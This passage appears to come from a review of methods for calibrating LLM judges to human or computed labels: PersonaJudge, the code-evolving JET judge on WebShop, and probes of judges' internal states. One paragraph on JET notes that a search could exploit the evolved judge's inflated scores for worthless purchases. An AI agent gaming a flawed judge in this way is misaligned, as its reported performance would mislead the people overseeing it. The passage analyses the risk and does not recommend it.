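On average, PersonaJudge didn't significantly beat the rule of always predicting a person's most frequent answer. The recommended setting, which uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet and eight examples with reasons, did better by 8 or 9 points. It also beat the same model without examples by 9.9 points on harmlessness and 5.8 on helpfulness. These gains are probably too high, because He and colleagues chose this setting from the 64 using the same test judgments they used to measure its accuracy. After a correction for testing 64 settings, only three significantly beat the simulated judge on harmlessness, and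 none did on helpfulness.

Neutral answers account for much of the difficulty. People chose neutral in 43.9% of harmlessness judgments, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 1.8% without examples and 15.5% with them. Accuracy for one annotator rose from 18% to 63% on average across the settings with this model, probably because that annotator was usually neutral. Average accuracy across annotators rose only from 48.2% to 50.2%, and predictions became less accurate for 12 of the 21.

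The choice of examples may be part of the problem. When a prompt contains more than one example, PersonaJudge balances neutral judgments against clear preferences, so a person who is neutral 80% of the time appears to be neutral half the time. This removes the information used by the strongest simple baseline, which always predicts the person's most frequent answer. Telling the model how often the person chooses neutral would require nothing extra, but the experiments didn't include this.

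The best evidence of personalisation is that the model was more accurate with a person's own examples than with another annotator's. Accuracy was 47.7% compared with 45.0% on harmlessness, and 51.5% compared with 47.1% on helpfulness. He et al. write that this advantage is negligible with one example and grows with more. On harmlessness, it did grow, from nothing with one example to about 4 points with eight. On helpfulness, it was already 4 points with one example and stayed near that level.

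The researchers also looked at judgments where a person disagreed with the majority of the three annotators who had seen the conversation. Excluding conversations without a majority, these made up 20.2% of harmlessness judgments and 23.3% of helpfulness judgments. PersonaJudge predicted 36.7% and 36.0% of them correctly. A method that always predicts the majority would get none right, as the researchers stress, but random guessing would get 33% right.

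Always predicting the majority answer would match only 79.8% of individual harmlessness judgments and 76.7% of helpfulness judgments. Even these figures are inflated, because each person's own vote helps decide the majority. When three people vote and there is a majority, at least two of them agree with it, so the result can't be below 67%. The figures imply that all three annotators agreed on only about 39% of the harmlessness conversations that had a majority, and 30% of the helpfulness ones. Some of the disagreement may come from carelessness or a change of mind. The researchers didn't ask annotators to repeat judgments, so nobody knows how often they would have given the same answer again.

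Annotators' reasons were the most useful addition to their choices. Adding them raised accuracy, averaged over models and numbers of examples, from 48.9% to 50.5% on harmlessness and from 50.1% to 53.7% on helpfulness. Adding the record of clicks and scrolling lowered it to 45.7% and 49.2%. However, annotators took slightly less than a minute to make a judgment and about five more minutes to explain it.

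### JET: evolving the judge's code

*JET* (Teng, Cai and An, 2026) used labels to rewrite a judge, then tested whether it could guide a search on different tasks. The main test was WebShop, a simulated shop with more than a million products. An agent receives a request, searches the shop and buys something, and WebShop scores the purchase from 0 to 1 by how well it meets the request. These computed scores are the labels, so no person judged the purchases.

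JET's judge is a program that extracts evidence from the record of a shopping session, has the language model GPT-OSS-120B assess that evidence, and adjusts the resulting score. Over 20 rounds, GPT-5.5 rewrote the program to bring its scores closer to WebShop's on 500 clothes-shopping sessions. Results on another 300 sessions determined which version was kept. On 300 further sessions, the judge's average error fell from 0.148 to 0.117.

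The researchers then froze the judge and used it to improve a shopping agent on 500 tasks in other categories, mostly garden products. GPT-5.5 rewrote the agent's code for 40 rounds. In each round, JET ran the new versions on every task, and a new version replaced the current best only if the judge gave it a higher average score. The judge also described what had gone wrong, and GPT-5.5 used these comments for the next rewrite. The search did not use WebShop's own scores.

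The table shows average WebShop scores for agents that started at about 0.31. Each row covers five searches. The new tasks were another 500 from the same categories.

| Source of the fitness score | Tasks used in the search | New tasks | New tasks with a perfect purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 rates its own versions | 0.614 | 0.626 | 24.8% |
| Judge with a fixed rubric | 0.697 | 0.701 | 37.2% |
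| Evolved judge | 0.780 | 0.792 | 50.6% |

The evolved judge therefore transferred from clothes to other products, and its advantage held on tasks the search had never used. It helped less when the search began with an agent already trained on clothes. That agent scored 0.639 on new tasks without further changes, 0.670 after a search guided by the fixed rubric, and 0.695 after one guided by the evolved judge.

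A separate series of experiments makes the size of the advantage less certain. With the same tasks, starting agent and number of rounds, searches guided by an evolved judge reached only 0.698 on the search tasks and 0.687 on new ones, close to the fixed rubric's results in the main experiment. Teng and colleagues didn't repeat the fixed rubric in this series, so the difference between the two judges could be smaller than it appears in the table. The series does support rewriting the whole program, because the agents reached 0.551 and 0.580 when GPT-5.5 could change only the judge's prompt.

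The evolved judge helped mainly by guiding the search towards better agents. In the main experiment, it always picked the best agent its search had produced. But perfect selection among the agents found with the fixed rubric would have raised their average only from 0.697 to 0.705, a gain equal to about a tenth of the evolved judge's lead.

Its scores became less accurate on the new categories, with an average error of 0.184 for agents from its own searches. Scores were especially inflated for purchases worth nothing. On two sets of 500 sessions from other runs, its average error for these purchases was 0.40 and 0.30, compared with 0.15 for the fixed rubric in both sets. The sets contained only 15 and 22 such purchases, but a search that produced more of them could exploit this error.

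The judge's code also shows how these labels differ from a latent preference, which has no exact scoring formula to recover. Removing the language model's assessment and keeping only the extraction and scoring code slightly lowered the average error on clothes, to 0.115. Fitting had produced code that approximated WebShop's scoring rule. In a second benchmark, where a program pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, the judge recovered the exact scoring formula in the first round.

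A computed score can also differ from a shopper's judgment. In one session, the agent was asked for an ivory and blue rug measuring 2 feet 3 inches by 6 feet and bought one measuring 2 feet by 8 feet. WebShop gave the purchase 0.8333, and the evolved judge predicted 0.8329. The fixed rubric gave it 0.32, partly because it wrongly penalized the price. But a shopper with a 6-foot space might well find 0.32 more accurate, since an 8-foot rug wouldn't fit.

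### Reading the judge's internal state

A judge can give the wrong verdict even when its internal state contains information that would support the right one. In *OPENING LLM JUDGES*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) trained probes to recover this information from 50 open models without changing the models.

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and normally only the last layer produces the verdict. One version of the probe applies the model's final output step to every layer, which gives the verdict the model would reach if it stopped there. For a model with 40 layers, this produces 40 numbers, and the probe learns a weight for each plus one constant, for a total of 41 parameters. A second version uses a 48-number summary of the raw internal state. Both versions process each pair of answers in both orders to cancel position bias.

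The table gives average agreement with human labels on six of the eight benchmarks, using the second version of the probe. The last column shows how accurately a classifier could predict the labels from the length of the answers alone.

| Benchmark | Stated verdict, both orders | Probe | Length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, adversarial pairs | 45.6% | 84.6% | 80% |
| RewardBench 2 | 68.4% | 90.7% | 96% |
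| MT-Bench | 69.7% | 75.6% | 62% |
| Chatbot Arena | 61.6% | 63.1% | 59% |
| JudgeBench | 54.5% | 54.8% | 52% |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness pairs | 58.2% | 55.5% | 49% |

The largest gains come from benchmarks where length predicts which answer is better. In LLMBar's adversarial pairs, the worse answer looks better on the surface, so a probe can gain a lot by learning to prefer the shorter answer. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested for this by removing the influence of length and eight other surface features. The probe still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when they shuffled the labels, so it had learned other information about quality. But removing those features eliminated more than a third of its 39-point gain.

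On Chatbot Arena, the probe gained only 1.5 points. On Anthropic's pairs, the source of PersonaJudge's conversations, it did worse than the stated verdict. The researchers suggest first checking how accurately length predicts the labels, and using a probe only if the accuracy is above roughly 75%. The probe gave no reliable advantage on two sets of answers that people had scored one at a time against a rubric.

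A probe fitted to 256 human labels had an average accuracy of 68.2% across six judges and four benchmarks, compared with 60.0% for the judges' verdicts averaged over both presentation orders. Telling the judges to ignore length and position gave 61.7%. Almost all of the probe's advantage came from LLMBar and RewardBench 2.

The probe's design is close to that of a scalar reward model, but training a scalar reward model usually changes the language model as well. The researchers didn't compare the accuracy of the two. Their nearest comparison is with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights inside the judge. Four judges averaged 55.0% accuracy from their stated verdicts, 63.4% with probes and 72.4% with LoRA, with the probes and LoRA trained on the same 256 labels. The probes achieved about half of LoRA's gain. On a set of safety preferences, the probe lowered accuracy from 66.7% to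 59.2%, while LoRA raised it to 75.3%.

The probe reached 75.3% in a comparison using 3,349 labels and the 24-billion-parameter model Mistral Small, compared with 70.0% for the stated verdict and 65.9% after retraining all of the model's weights. But Mukherjee and Sitaram used standard, untuned settings for the retraining, and they don't claim that a probe would beat a well-trained judge. A scalar reward model trained on the same labels could do better or worse than either.

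A policy can also be trained on the recovered preferences. On LLMBar, a small policy trained on pairs labelled by a probe scored 78.7% on 80 held-out examples. A policy trained on the judge's stated verdicts scored 46.3%, and one trained on human labels scored 82.5%. On RewardBench 2, using the probe's labels instead of the stated verdicts gained at most 3 points.

### Labels, effort and new tasks

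| | Labels | What the labels record | What is fitted | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaJudge | 40 judgments per person, with up to eight in each prompt | One person's choices and reasons | The examples in the prompt | The model's weights and the instructions |
| JET | 500 sessions for training and 300 for selection | Scores computed by a program | The judge's code and prompt | The model's weights, and the whole judge during the search |
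| Probe | 256 or 3,349 pairs | Human labels from public benchmarks | One weight per layer and a constant | The judge's weights and prompt |

The number of labels doesn't reliably show how much human effort they take. At the pace of the annotators who worked with He and colleagues, one person needs about four hours to make 40 judgments with reasons. In the same time, that person could make about 256 judgments without reasons, enough for a probe. A developer could cut the four hours to about two by collecting 40 quick judgments and asking for reasons only for the 16 that PersonaJudge will use. JET's 800 labels took no human time because WebShop computed them.

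The methods also differ in whether the fitted judge works on new material. JET's judge kept most of its accuracy because the scoring rule was the same for rugs as for clothes. A probe depends much more on its training data. When Mukherjee and Sitaram trained one on LLMBar and used it on RewardBench 2, accuracy fell by 29 points. PersonaJudge was tested only on the same kind of conversation its examples came from. A developer who uses a probe or a person's examples to guide a search or a training run would need to collect new judgments along the way, as with a reward model that becomes outdated.
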